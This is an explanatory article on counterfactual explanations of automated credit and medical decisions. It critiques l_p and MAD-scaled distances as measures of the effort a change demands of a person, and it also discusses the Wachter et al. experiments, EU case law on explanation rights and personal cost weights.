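# Counterfactual explanations and the cost of change to a person: the limits of l_p distance and the alternatives to it

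## What a counterfactual explanation asks a person to change

A counterfactual explanation states which input values, had they been different, would have changed a model's decision about a person. In the standard example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have lent to the same applicant on £45,000. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) used this example when it proposed such statements as a way to explain automated decisions. The proposal was made partly because the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, mentions an explanation of automated decisions only once, in a passage with no binding force. A modern model may also have millions of internal parameters, which no customer could make sense of, but a customer can use a statement about income.

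Computer scientists took up the idea and have written many programs that produce such explanations. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 methods. Many different changes would usually have reversed the decision, so a program has to select one. It usually selects the input values closest to the person's own that would have led to a yes. This works as advice only if closeness in the model's inputs matches what the change would demand of the person, and often it does not.

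### One lender, one applicant

These models take a list of facts about a person, called features, such as income or years in the current job, and return a yes or a no. A linear model, one of the simplest kinds, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and returns a yes if the total reaches a threshold. Linear models remain common in banking, partly because the rules there favour models that staff can explain and document, as Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*.

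An invented lender keeps the arithmetic small. Its score is

0.2 × income in thousands of dollars + 2 × years in the current job + 1 for a degree − 1 for any past default

and it lends to anyone who scores 8 or more. The applicant earns $30,000, has spent one year in the job, has no degree and once defaulted on a debt. That makes 6 + 2 + 0 − 1 = 7, one point short.

Think of each person as a point in a space with one axis for every feature. The threshold cuts this space in two, with the combinations that earn a loan on one side and the rest on the other. The surface between them, where the score is exactly 8, is the decision boundary. A counterfactual explanation picks out some point on the approving side, and four single changes would take this applicant there. Each is worth exactly the missing point:

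- $5,000 more income (0.2 × 5)
- six more months in the job (2 × 0.5)
- a degree
- a record with no default in it

Mixtures also work, such as $2,500 more income and three more months. All of these are true counterfactual explanations of the same refusal, and the definition does not rank them.

### Understanding, contesting and changing a decision

Whether a ranking matters depends on what the explanation is for. Wachter and colleagues list three purposes: to help a person understand a decision, to give grounds for contesting it, and to show what could change so that the next decision is different.

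Any of the four statements is enough to help the applicant understand the decision, and all four together would be better. The one about the default may be the most informative, since it shows that the lender still counts an old debt against the applicant. Wachter and colleagues say that several varied explanations will often help more than the closest one alone.

For a person contesting a decision, the best counterfactual is one that exposes a mistake or an improper ground. Suppose a lender refuses a loan because of a default that belongs to someone else with the same name. From the statement "with no default on file, you would have had the loan", the applicant learns which entry to dispute, and it doesn't matter that nobody can undo a default. Wachter and colleagues have this use in mind when they defend treating features as independent, because a person checking a file for errors can sensibly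 assume that a wrong entry in one field doesn't affect the others.

American credit law has an older practice with a similar aim. Lenders who refuse credit must state their specific reasons, in practice no more than four. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) describe these notices as closer to a justification than to guidance. They argue that if the aim is justification, the features that are difficult or impossible to change may be the ones to mention. An explanation that names only the easy changes could hide that a decision depended on something like race.

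An explanation meant purely for understanding still has to leave things out, so someone needs a rule for choosing what to include. That rule can select by relevance or by what matters legally, and it need not measure the burden a change would place on the person.

Recourse is a change that a person can make to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one, and the word also covers advice to make that change. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a rejected applicant's question about why they were refused from their question about what they can do to get the loan in future. Answering the second question means finding the possible change that would be least trouble, which requires a cost function that assigns a number to the burden of moving from one set of feature values to another. Karimi and colleagues therefore treat explaining a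 refusal as minimising the distance between two profiles, and recommending an action as a separate problem of minimising its cost. They also observe that researchers often solve the distance problem even when they want recommendations, because the cost problem requires knowledge of how the features affect one another.

### Four distances

Subtracting one profile from another, feature by feature, gives a list of changes d_1, d_2, …, d_n. The usual measures of distance between the profiles combine these changes into one number in different ways.

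- l_0 = the number of changes that are not zero
- l_1 = |d_1| + |d_2| + … + |d_n|
- l_2 = √(d_1² + d_2² + … + d_n²)
- l_infinity = the largest of |d_1|, |d_2|, …, |d_n|

The last three are l_p norms, given by the formula (|d_1|^p + … + |d_n|^p)^(1/p). Setting p to 1 or 2 gives l_1 or l_2, and as p approaches infinity the result approaches the size of the largest change, which is l_∞. l_0 is called a norm but isn't one, because doubling every change would double a norm but leaves l_0 the same. In this literature, a small l_1 distance is usually called proximity, and a small number of changed features sparsity.

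*On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) defends l_1 by arguing that, for independent features, the total effort is plausibly the sum of the efforts on each, and that each effort grows in proportion to the change. It defends l_0 by arguing that people can attend to only a few things at once, even if changing fewer things takes more effort in total. Both claims about people are at least arguable, but neither provides a unit of effort. Adding the effort of getting a raise to the effort of earning a degree makes sense only if both are on one scale, and the raw numbers in a loan file are not.

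In practice, reducing one distance can increase another. Ahmed and colleagues score methods on l_2, which they treat as the overall cost of the recommended changes, and on l_0. On a credit default data set with 20 features and a linear model, their version of the method of Wachter and colleagues moved people an average l_2 distance of only 0.128 but altered 7.7 features. Another method, CoGS, altered one feature per person, with an l_2 distance of 0.331. *GeCo* (2021), a paper about a fast search program, reports that once the search included a penalty on l_0, it always changed a single feature on two standard data sets, though that change could be larger than several small ones. Karimi and colleagues describe a compromise that adds up all four distances, each with a weight that the practitioner sets. The weights then determine which advice counts as easier to follow, and the distances provide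 no basis for choosing them.

### What each distance would advise

In the applicant's case, a yes/no feature counts as 0 or 1. When only one feature changes, the l_1, l_2 and l_infinity distances all equal the size of that change.

| Change | Distance, job time in years | Distance, job time in months |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 more income | 5 | 5 |
| Six more months in the job | 0.5 | 6 |
| A degree | 1 | 1 |
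| No past default | 1 | 1 |

If the lender's file records job time in years, the nearest point by l_1 distance is the one with six more months in the job, so the advice is to wait. If the file records job time in months, waiting becomes the farthest of the four options, and the degree and the clean record tie for nearest. The advice depends on the unit, even though the lender's rule and the applicant are the same in both cases.

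Otto and colleagues give the general reason. For a linear model whose features can take any value, there is always an l_1-nearest point that changes one feature only, the feature with the largest weight. Job time has a weight of 2 per year, the largest in the lender's formula. Per month the weight is about 0.17, the smallest. (The result carries over to this applicant even though a degree is all or nothing, because the degree happens to supply exactly the one missing point.)

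The tie between the degree and the default is a worse problem than the one with units. Getting a degree takes years of study and a good deal of money, and erasing a default would mean changing the past, but l_p distance counts each as 1 because each flips a single yes/no feature.

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) offers a standard remedy for half of this problem by separating the set of changes open to a person from the cost of each. Some features, such as age or a past default, are immutable. Others can change in only one direction, since someone can gain a doctorate but not lose one. Treating the default as immutable stops the program from recommending that the applicant erase it. But with income in thousands of dollars and job time in months, the degree is still the smallest change, at a distance of 1, compared with 5 for the raise and 6 for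 the wait. If the applicant also rules out study, the choice between the raise and the wait still depends on the units. The raise is the smaller change in the units above, but with income in dollars its distance becomes 5,000, while the wait stays at 6.

The other distances do no better. Under l_0 all four changes tie, since each alters one feature, so a lender has no basis for choosing one to recommend. l_infinity counts only the largest change. Smaller changes to other features add nothing to the distance, so the nearest point spreads the change over as many features as it can. With job time in years, that point has about $455 more income and about 5.5 more months in the job, at a distance of 0.45. If every feature could take any value, it would also include about a quarter of a degree. l_2 falls in between and divides the change in proportion to the weights, which gives just under six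 more months in the job and about $50 more income, an amount an adviser would probably not mention.

When job time is measured in months, the smallest l_infinity distance to a counterfactual is 1. Getting a degree alone has this distance, and so does getting a degree, a clean record and a $1,000 raise together.

Dividing each feature by its typical spread in the data removes the dependence on units. Wachter and colleagues divide by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of a feature's values from their own median. The scaled distance does not necessarily measure effort. Any such scaling also preserves two other properties of l_p distance, which Beretta (2026) calls translational invariance and symmetry in the thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change*. The thesis finds that l_p distance is still the most widely used cost.

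Translational invariance means that a change counts the same wherever it starts. In Beretta's example, two people who earn $8,000 and $1,200 a month are both told they need $700 more, and the distance is the same for both. Symmetry means that a change counts the same as its reverse, so raising the applicant's salary from $30,000 to $35,000 counts the same as lowering it from $35,000 to $30,000. Karimi and colleagues point out that it is easier to spend $500 than to save it. Both properties are harmless in a measure of how similar two files are, but they look wrong in a measure of what a person would have to go through.

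Ustun and colleagues require only that a cost function assign zero cost to making no change and never assign a lower cost to a larger change. All four distances meet these requirements, as do countless other functions, including ones that assign a far higher cost to the degree than to six months of waiting. The definition leaves open what should replace distance, and whether the costs should come from the population's data, a model of causes and delays, other people's judgments, or the applicant.

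## The original method, tried on law students and diabetes patients

In their original 2017 proposal, Wachter and colleagues divided each feature by its usual spread. They described a search program that uses this scaled distance and tried it on the records of law students and of women at risk of diabetes.

### The search

To train a model, a program adjusts the model's weights until its outputs fit a set of known cases. The search for a counterfactual keeps those weights fixed and adjusts the person's data instead. For a person x, a model f and a wanted output y′, it looks for the profile x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

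λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + distance(x, x′)

The first part is a penalty for missing the wanted output, y′, and λ (lambda) sets how much this penalty counts relative to distance. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to y′.

The invented loan applicant shows what λ does. Suppose that only income can change, by t thousand dollars, and that the distance is simply t. The applicant starts one point short and gains 0.2 points per thousand, so the sum is λ(0.2t − 1)² + t. The best raise for each λ is then:

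| λ | Raise | Score (8 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 or less | none | 7 |
| 10 | $3,750 | 7.75 |
| 100 | $4,875 | 7.975 |
| 1,000 | $4,987.50 | 7.9975 |

The recommended raise always falls short of $5,000, because near the threshold another dollar hardly reduces the squared gap to the target but still adds its full amount to the distance. An applicant who followed the advice for λ = 100 and earned $4,875 more would be refused again. The program therefore needs a very large λ or a target slightly above the threshold.

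A very large λ also makes the search unstable, because the sum then forms a deep, narrow valley along the decision boundary. Russell, one of the three original authors, describes this problem in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) and gives up this way of searching. His replacement, which works for linear models, treats the threshold as a fixed requirement and minimises only the distance.

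A neural network's output can rise and fall irregularly as the inputs change, so the sum may have several low points, and a search that only moves downhill can stop in a poor one. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search several times from random profiles and keep the best result. They suggest that the other low points could serve as a varied set of explanations for the same person. For a linear model, however, the sum has only one low point, as Russell notes, so every restart would give an applicant to the invented lender the same advice.

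Other researchers were already using nearly the same calculation to find the smallest change to a photograph that makes an image classifier mislabel it. These changes are often too slight for a person to see. Wachter and colleagues suspect that the altered images lie just outside the range of real ones. They take this as a warning that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to describe a possible state of affairs as to be close to the person's data.

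### Why they divided by MAD

The distance in the sum is the l_1 distance, with each change divided by the median absolute deviation of its feature:

distance = |d_1| / MAD_1 + |d_2| / MAD_2 + … + |d_n| / MAD_n

If five people earn $20,000, $28,000, $30,000, $35,000 and $200,000, their median income is $30,000. Their incomes differ from the median by $10,000, $2,000, $0, $5,000 and $170,000. The median of these deviations, the MAD, is $5,000, so a raise of $5,000 counts as a distance of 1.

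Wachter and colleagues wanted a change to count for less in a feature that varies a lot across the population. The standard deviation, the more common measure of spread, would also do this, but extreme values distort it. For the five incomes above it is about $69,000, almost entirely because of one rich person, so a $5,000 raise would count as a distance of only 0.07. MAD would stay at $5,000 even if the rich person earned $1 billion.

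They chose l_1 over a squared distance because l_1 tends to leave most features unchanged. An explanation with only one or two changes is easier to convey and understand.

### Five law students

"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" shows how much the choice of distance matters by running the same search with three distances on data about American law students. A small neural network, with 941 weights by the paper's count, predicted a student's average grade in the first year of law school. Its inputs were the student's earlier grade average, law school entrance test (LSAT) score and race, coded as 1 for black and 0 for white. A predicted score of 0 stood for an average student. For each of five students, the search looked for changes to the inputs that would make the prediction exactly 0.

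The first runs treated race as an ordinary number and gave it values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. Every search was then run twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and the closer result was kept. The table gives the resulting grade average and test score.

| Student | Actual data | Plain squared distance | Squared distance, scaled | l_1 divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, white, above average | 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
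| 2, white, above average | 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3, black, below average | 3.3, 28.0 | 5.3, 28.9 | 3.4, 33.4 | 3.3, 33.5 |
| 4, black, below average | 2.4, 28.5 | 4.8, 29.4 | 2.6, 35.7 | 2.4, 35.8 |
| 5, white, below average | 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

The plain squared distance gave four of the five students an impossible grade average, since American averages normally run from 0 to 4. It treats one grade point as equal to one test point, although a grade point is a much larger difference. When the l_1 distance is scaled by MAD, the grades stay the same, and the advice for students 1, 2 and 5 is a single new test score.

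The counterfactuals for students 3 and 4 also change their race to white, whichever distance the search uses. Nobody can act on that change, but it shows that the network's predictions for them depend on race. Wachter and colleagues add that an explanation that leaves out race doesn't prove that race was irrelevant. For example, none of the white students' explanations includes race, though the same network scored all five students.

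Russell repeated the test on the same five students with a simpler linear model and a program that produces several explanations per person. After each explanation, the program rules out the change it has just used and searches again. Student 2, with a grade average of 3.7 and a test score of 48, now got two explanations. The model would have predicted a below-average year if the test score had been 32.3, or if the student had been black.

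Students 1 and 2 have a different problem. Their explanations tell them how to do worse, because the method sets the same target for everyone. Student 1 could reach the average by losing five points on the test, and student 2 by losing 15.6. This is useful for describing how safe a good result is, and the authors did want people to receive explanations of favourable decisions too. But student 5 needs to gain 16.6 points, and the scaled distance counts that as only slightly farther than student 2's loss. The gain would take months of study, if it is possible at all, while the loss could happen in one bad morning.

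### Women at risk of diabetes

The second experiment used medical records of women of Pima (Native American) heritage. A similar network took eight inputs, among them age, number of pregnancies and body mass index, and returned a risk of diabetes between 0 and 1. The search looked for changes that would bring a woman's risk to 0.5, using l_1 with MAD and keeping every value within the range of the training data.

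The first woman's explanation was that she would have scored 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level had been 154.3. For the second woman, the insulin level was 169.5. For the third, the explanation used a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5.

Wachter and colleagues compare these statements to the risk factors that doctors already quote, such as a body mass index above 40. The comparison is fair if the aim is to describe a patient's risk, but the statements are much weaker as advice. The paper doesn't print the women's actual readings, so readers can't tell whether the insulin levels should go up or down. A patient also can't change her insulin level directly, only through changes in diet, weight or medication, for example. Those changes would probably shift her glucose and body mass index too, while the explanation holds every other input fixed.

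### Two faults in the scaling

The scaled squared distance, Equation 6 in the paper, divides each squared change by the feature's standard deviation, so the result depends on the feature's units. If the standard deviation of income is $20,000, a $5,000 raise gives 25 / 20 = 1.25 when income is measured in thousands of dollars and 25,000,000 / 20,000 = 1,250 when it is measured in dollars. Dividing by the standard deviation before squaring removes the units and gives 0.0625 in both cases.

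The results suggest that the mistake is only in the printed formula. Under a squared distance, the search changes each feature in proportion to the feature's effect on the output times its divisor. With the plain distance, where every divisor is 1, the students' grades moved 2.2 to 2.7 times as far as their test scores. After scaling, test scores moved 36 to 79 times as far as grades, so the divisor for test scores must have been roughly 100 to 200 times the divisor for grades.

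If those divisors were standard deviations, test scores would vary by 25 points or more even if grades varied by only a quarter of a point. That is hardly possible, because the five students' scores range only from 18.3 to 48. If the divisors were squared standard deviations, test scores would vary 10 to 14 times as much as grades, which is believable. These estimates are approximate because the published figures are rounded. The experiment was probably sound, but a programmer who copies the formula from the paper will bring back the dependence on units that scaling should remove.

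The other fault is in MAD itself. Suppose 70% of a lender's customers have no degree, which is coded as 0. The median is then 0, and 70% of customers are at a distance of 0 from it, so the MAD is 0 too. Dividing by it makes the distance to having a degree infinite for anyone who lacks one. The same happens with any feature for which more than half of people share one value, such as the number of past defaults.

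A program that followed the formula literally would never change such a feature. Race was one, because only 6% of the law students in the data were black, yet the search changed it for students 3 and 4. Wachter and colleagues must have divided by something else, but they don't say what.

Russell acknowledges the fault two years later and uses the standard deviation for yes/no features, with a factor of about 1.48 to match MAD, because the standard deviation of bell-shaped data is about 1.48 times its MAD. By this rule, changing a feature that divides people evenly adds about 3 to the distance. Changing race in the law school data adds about 6.2, as much as moving the test score by more than six times its MAD. Changing a rarer characteristic adds more distance, which can hide discrimination. Russell points out that if the model had been slightly less biased, the original search might always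 have changed the test score instead, and nobody would have seen the effect of race.

*Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* (2022) repeats the objection to using MAD for yes/no features. *CERTIFAI* (2019), an early program for generating counterfactuals, avoids the problem by scaling only the numerical features and counting mismatches in the others. This again puts a degree and a clean record at the same distance from the loan applicant.

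### How the authors defended their choices

Wachter and colleagues called the scaled distance a sensible first choice, to be refined for the subject and the task, and left better distances to future research. They thought the choice of explanation should also depend on whether the feature can change, how likely the change is in real life and what the person is able to do.

Their defence of treating features as independent when people are checking a file for errors can also be made statistically. Suppose that mistakes in different fields occur independently and follow a Laplace distribution, in which each further unit of error makes a mistake less likely by the same factor. The probability of a set of mistakes then depends only on its scaled l_1 distance, and the most probable set is the one with the smallest distance. The nearest counterfactual is therefore the likeliest clerical mistake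 that could have led to the refusal. This is a good reason for choosing l_1 when the aim is to contest a decision. It is a weaker reason for scaling by MAD, which measures how much people differ from each other, because mistakes are not necessarily larger in features where people differ more. The argument also does not take into account how hard it would be for a person to change.

They also had a practical reason. A model of how the features affect one another is difficult to build, and lenders or hospitals would then have to explain it to lay people. They thought this would be extremely challenging, and possibly irrelevant, for inputs such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They accepted that an accurate causal model could help an expert, such as a doctor choosing a treatment, and that unforeseen links between features could spoil the advice, for instance when a higher income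 comes with a change of career. They suggested that explanations in such cases change both features together. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan raised similar objections much more forcefully in 2019.

Advice about the future also depends on the model staying the same. Wachter and colleagues propose that a company could promise by contract to give the favourable decision to anyone who meets the stated terms within a certain period. Without such a promise, an explanation can go out of date even if the company doesn't change its model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes an applicant who is two years older by the time she has made the change. With a complex model, her new age may be enough for her to be refused again.

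### The Court of Justice and a €10 phone contract

In the legal half of their 2017 paper, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contains no binding right to an explanation. Its Articles 13 to 15 do entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but they took this to mean a general description of the system, without the reasons for any individual decision. They therefore offered counterfactual explanations as something companies should provide beyond what the law required. Selbst and Powles argued in the same year that the rights in the GDPR, taken together, did require explanations in practice, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts.

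The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since decided the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her unable to pay. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the company gave her information that showed very good credit standing, said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and said the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the law, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it considered the information sufficient. She sued again. The second court appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose its mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her on each factor, and a list of scores that the same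 rule had produced in the year surrounding her assessment. The court then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose to her.

The Court held on 27 February 2025 that she has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also cannot use the complexity of its system as a reason not to explain. The judges added that, for credit profiles of this kind, a national court could accept a statement of how much the outcome would have changed if the customer's data had been different.

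That is a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment does not use the term. It is optional for the national court. The Court's independent adviser, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), had asked for more detail in his earlier opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. He wanted companies to describe their method, their criteria and the weight of each criterion, but the Court's answer leaves out the weights.

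The Court ruled that a company claiming trade secrets must show the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Wachter and colleagues had recommended counterfactuals partly because they reveal little about the model, but they reveal more about simple models. If the invented lender tells the applicant that either $5,000 more income or six more months in the job would have been enough, the applicant can work out that the lender counts a year in the job as equal to $10,000 of income.

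The right covers only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Since a 2023 judgment in another case, a credit agency's score can itself count as such a decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) suggests that the GDPR can also guide how the Consumer Credit Directive is interpreted, since the directive's duty to explain is worded similarly.

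The law may still change, because the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22, which governs automated decisions. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament. Separate rules in the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, will apply from 2 December 2027 (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

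The Court held that the right's main purpose is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. The Court's reasoning does not include helping them get a better decision next time, and Wachter and colleagues had found no such aim in the GDPR either. The Court therefore did not require that the change in the data be one the person could make. The invented lender could tell the applicant about the missing $5,000, the missing six months, the degree or the old default, and the judgment contains no rule for choosing among them.

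## More pay or six more months in the job: why scaled distance is not effort

Barocas and colleagues discuss a borrower with the same choice as the invented applicant, who could get credit by earning $5,000 more a year or staying six more months in the job. Which is easier depends on the borrower's circumstances and how soon they need the credit. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, the borrower has no reason to pursue it, because staying in the job for those six months would be enough. A borrower who needs credit now and can start a better-paid job straight away will find it more useful to know about the income option, at least if the lender doesn't penalise the short time in the new job.

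These two borrowers may have identical files. Any other profile is then equally far from both, whatever the norm and scaling, so a program that minimises distance gives them the same advice. Dividing by MAD puts the features on one scale, but Barocas and colleagues argue that it is the wrong scale for advice, and that a person often cannot simply change a feature.

### From a feature to an action

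Some features correspond to an obvious action. A person who needs fewer open lines of credit can cancel a card or pay off a loan. Income is less simple, because the applicant could ask for a raise, work more hours or look for another job. At $30,000 for a 40-hour week, the applicant earns about $14.40 an hour, so another $5,000 takes nearly seven extra hours every week of the year. A raise might take one awkward conversation, or the employer may have no money for it. All these routes end at $35,000, and a distance compares only the profiles before and after the change, so it is the same for each route.

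Scaled distance also assigns a number to changes that no action would bring about. Beretta gives the example of a student who fails a multiple-choice calculus exam with five of ten answers correct. The student would have passed by answering A to question 3 and B to question 6, but knowing that won't help with a different paper a week later. The useful advice is to review derivatives and integrals, which the marking scheme doesn't take as an input.

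More effort can even go with a shorter distance. Karimi and colleagues compare two people with headaches. One takes more than the recommended dose of medicine and still has a headache, while the other takes the recommended dose and recovers. The first person took more medicine but moved the shorter distance.

Barocas and colleagues treat what lenders call gaming as another case of the gap between features and actions. A lender that recommends a higher income expects the applicant to get it in a particular way, but the applicant may find another. A relative with a small business could put the applicant on the payroll for $5,000 a year and quietly take the money back. The applicant's recorded income would rise by the recommended amount with almost no effort, but they would be no better able to repay.

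The gap between scaled distance and effort matters least when the person already has an action in mind. Wachter and colleagues mention a rejected applicant who wants to know whether it would be worth reapplying after an immediate pay rise, and a counterfactual about income answers that question.

### Two lenders, one applicant

Two hypothetical lenders use the invented formula with the same weights and the same threshold of 8. Only their customers differ, so the lenders divide by different MADs when they look for the nearest counterfactual by l_1 distance.

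| | Lender 1 | Lender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| MAD of income | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| MAD of time in the job | 2 years | 1 year |
| Distance of $5,000 more income | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Distance of six more months | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Nearer option | six more months | $5,000 more income |

The applicant sends the same file to both lenders. Lender 1 recommends waiting and lender 2 recommends earning more, although the applicant's job, employer and prospects are the same in both cases.

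Another norm wouldn't help, because l_2 and l_infinity give the same distance as l_1 when only one feature changes. Under these norms, changing both features can be nearer than changing one, but the nearest combination still differs between the lenders. With l_infinity, lender 1 would suggest about $1,670 more income and four more months in the job, and lender 2 would suggest $3,000 and about ten weeks.

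The two MADs act as an exchange rate between income and time in the job. A year in the job counts for as much distance as $5,000 of income at lender 1 and $15,000 at lender 2. In the scoring formula, a year is worth $10,000. Waiting is therefore nearer when the rate from the customer data is below $10,000 a year, and the raise is nearer when it is above. In Barocas and colleagues' illustration, one lender equates a year in the job with $5,000 and a competitor equates it with $10,000. The first would tell this applicant to wait, and at the second the two options would tie. Lender 1 could also reverse its advice by accident if it bought another company's customers and its MAD for income rose above $20,000.

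The spread of a feature across people is weak evidence of how easily one person can change it. Customers have different incomes largely because they have different careers. Age is the clearest example, since it varies widely and nobody can choose it. With a MAD of 12 years, being five years younger is a change of 0.42, a smaller distance than the applicant's raise at lender 1. A program can exclude age, but income stays in the calculation, with a scale chosen by the same reasoning.

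Barocas and colleagues want a reference point outside the data, and suggest the money, effort or time the change takes. They do not explain how to add these up, and people would add them up differently. Suppose the applicant needs the loan to replace a car, and would pay $500 to avoid the trouble of getting the raise. If each month without a car costs $150 in taxis and lost shifts, waiting six months costs $900 and the raise is cheaper. If a bus stops outside the door and reduces that to $20 a month, waiting costs $120 and is much cheaper than the raise.

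Many philosophers face a version of the same problem because they analyse counterfactual statements by asking what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours. Wachter and colleagues note that philosophers have long debated how to measure this similarity without reaching consensus. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) grants that people can sometimes agree on an ordering when they compare natural features, but argues that the choice of the most similar worlds has ethical implications. Lenders make such a choice when they pick a scale. Karimi and colleagues quote a legal analysis that found no formal legal guidance on the right metric. An applicant who reads "six more months" cannot know that another scale would have given different advice. Barocas and colleagues therefore want the law to make lenders disclose how they generate their explanations.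 They also suggest exploring a duty to act in the applicant's best interests, like the duty lawyers owe their clients.

### Effects outside the loan file

A change that helps a person get a loan may harm them in other ways. In one of Barocas and colleagues' examples, a person is considering a job with better health insurance. They are unlikely to stay in their current job to satisfy a lender that wants longer tenure, since staying would mean giving up the better insurance. The lender has no record of the insurance, so it cannot take this loss into account.

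A change can also benefit the applicant apart from the loan. An extra $5,000 a year is welcome whether or not the loan is approved, while six more months in the same job may bring no other benefit. If the money is worth more to the applicant than the trouble of earning it, the raise has a negative cost, which a distance cannot represent because distances are never negative. Plenty of people have never asked for a raise they could get, so the applicant may still have this option.

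The usual example of harmful advice is a recommendation to earn less. Barocas and colleagues thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would learn such a relationship or be allowed to. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, later found one in a model they had trained on public credit data. The model rejected an applicant with a monthly income of $4,100 and would have approved them only if their income had fallen by $581 or more. This was a research model, and a lender would probably have caught the problem. But it was built with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many small decision trees and can learn such rules unless the designer adds a constraint.

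The same model refused someone who was using 99% of their available credit. It would have approved them at 66%, refused them at 55%, and approved them again below about 50%. Barocas and colleagues had warned about models like this, in which a larger improvement doesn't always help. People rarely hit a target exactly, and someone who paid off more debt than the explanation required could be refused again.

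Even getting the loan may not be the right goal. Suppose the invented lender charges 15% interest to people who score 8 and 9% to people who score 9. On $10,000 over three years, the 9% loan would save the applicant about $1,000, which may well be worth another six months in the job. But an applicant who is told only about the nearest approval, the 15% loan, won't learn that the cheaper one exists. Barocas and colleagues add that a lender that picks the target for the applicant could pick the rate most profitable to itself.

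### What the formula assumes about people

A scaled l_p distance has the form

cost = (|d_1 / s_1|^p + … + |d_n / s_n|^p)^(1/p)

where d_i is the change in feature i and s_i is its scale, such as the MAD. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) points out that methods of this kind in effect draw their counterfactuals from a ball centred on the person, when they should come from the population the data describe. Used as a measure of effort, the formula also commits its user to five claims about people, and each has easy counterexamples.

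The absolute values produce the symmetry that Beretta criticises, which makes little sense for time in the job. Going from a year to 18 months takes six months, but nobody can go directly from a year to six months, because a person who leaves starts again at zero. Beretta expects improvement always to take more effort than deterioration, which is probably right, but a change that takes little effort can still leave a person much worse off. The applicant whom Cheon and colleagues describe could perhaps lose $581 a month by asking for fewer hours, and would then be about $7,000 a year poorer.

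The formula uses only the differences d_i, so it is translation invariant: a step of a given size counts the same wherever it starts. This is roughly true of time in the job, because six months last as long for a newcomer as for a veteran. It is false for income, both between rich and poor people and for a single applicant. The formula treats the second $5,000 as exactly as easy as the first, but the applicant might find seven extra hours of work a week without much difficulty and have to give up sleep for the next seven.

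The formula also has no term for interactions between changes, so it treats features as if they changed separately. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) mentions advice to increase both salary and savings, although savings depend on salary. One raise could increase both, but l_1 would count each change separately and overstate the effort. It can also understate effort. Overtime and an evening degree compete for the same hours, so doing both is harder than the sum of their distances suggests, and impossible for some people.

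Each scale s_i is set per feature, so a given change counts the same for everyone. Beretta lists some of what this leaves out. Changing jobs is easier for people who have jobs nearby, a bus to reach them and nobody at home who needs care. A raise is easier to get for someone who gets on well with the boss. Suppose two people each earn $30,000 and have been in their jobs for a year, but one has a contract that ends in three months. At lender 1, both are 0.25 away from approval by waiting, but the one whose contract is ending can't stay in the job long enough. Such differences are unlikely to cancel out across the population. Budde and colleagues quote the philosophical critics Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, who suspect that disadvantaged people need recourse most often and have the least time, energy and money to pursue it.

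Finally, the formula doesn't include how long a change takes, so a raise next week and the same raise in two years are equally distant. A raise that takes six months or longer doesn't help the applicant get this loan, because by then they will have been in the job long enough to qualify without it. Advice to wait six months doesn't help someone who has to pay a deposit on Friday, however small the distance.

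### What personal weights would repair

An obvious improvement is to drop the assumption that a given change is equally hard for everyone. Budde and colleagues write a personal cost as a weighted sum over features, where a higher weight means that this person finds the feature harder to change.

Whether they also make the two lenders agree depends on how the person states them. Suppose the applicant gives every extra $1,000 of income a cost of 3 and every month of waiting a cost of 2. The raise then costs 15 and the wait costs 12 at both lenders. Suppose instead that the applicant says only that waiting is one and a half times as hard as earning more, and each lender multiplies its scaled distance for the wait by 1.5. At lender 1 the raise still costs 0.5 and the wait now costs 0.375. At lender 2 the figures are 0.33 and 0.75. The lenders still give opposite advice, because the applicant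 didn't say how much extra income and how many months were being compared, and each lender filled in those amounts from its own customer data. Budde and colleagues turn people's rankings or difficulty scores into weights on a distance, so their method seems to have this weakness too.

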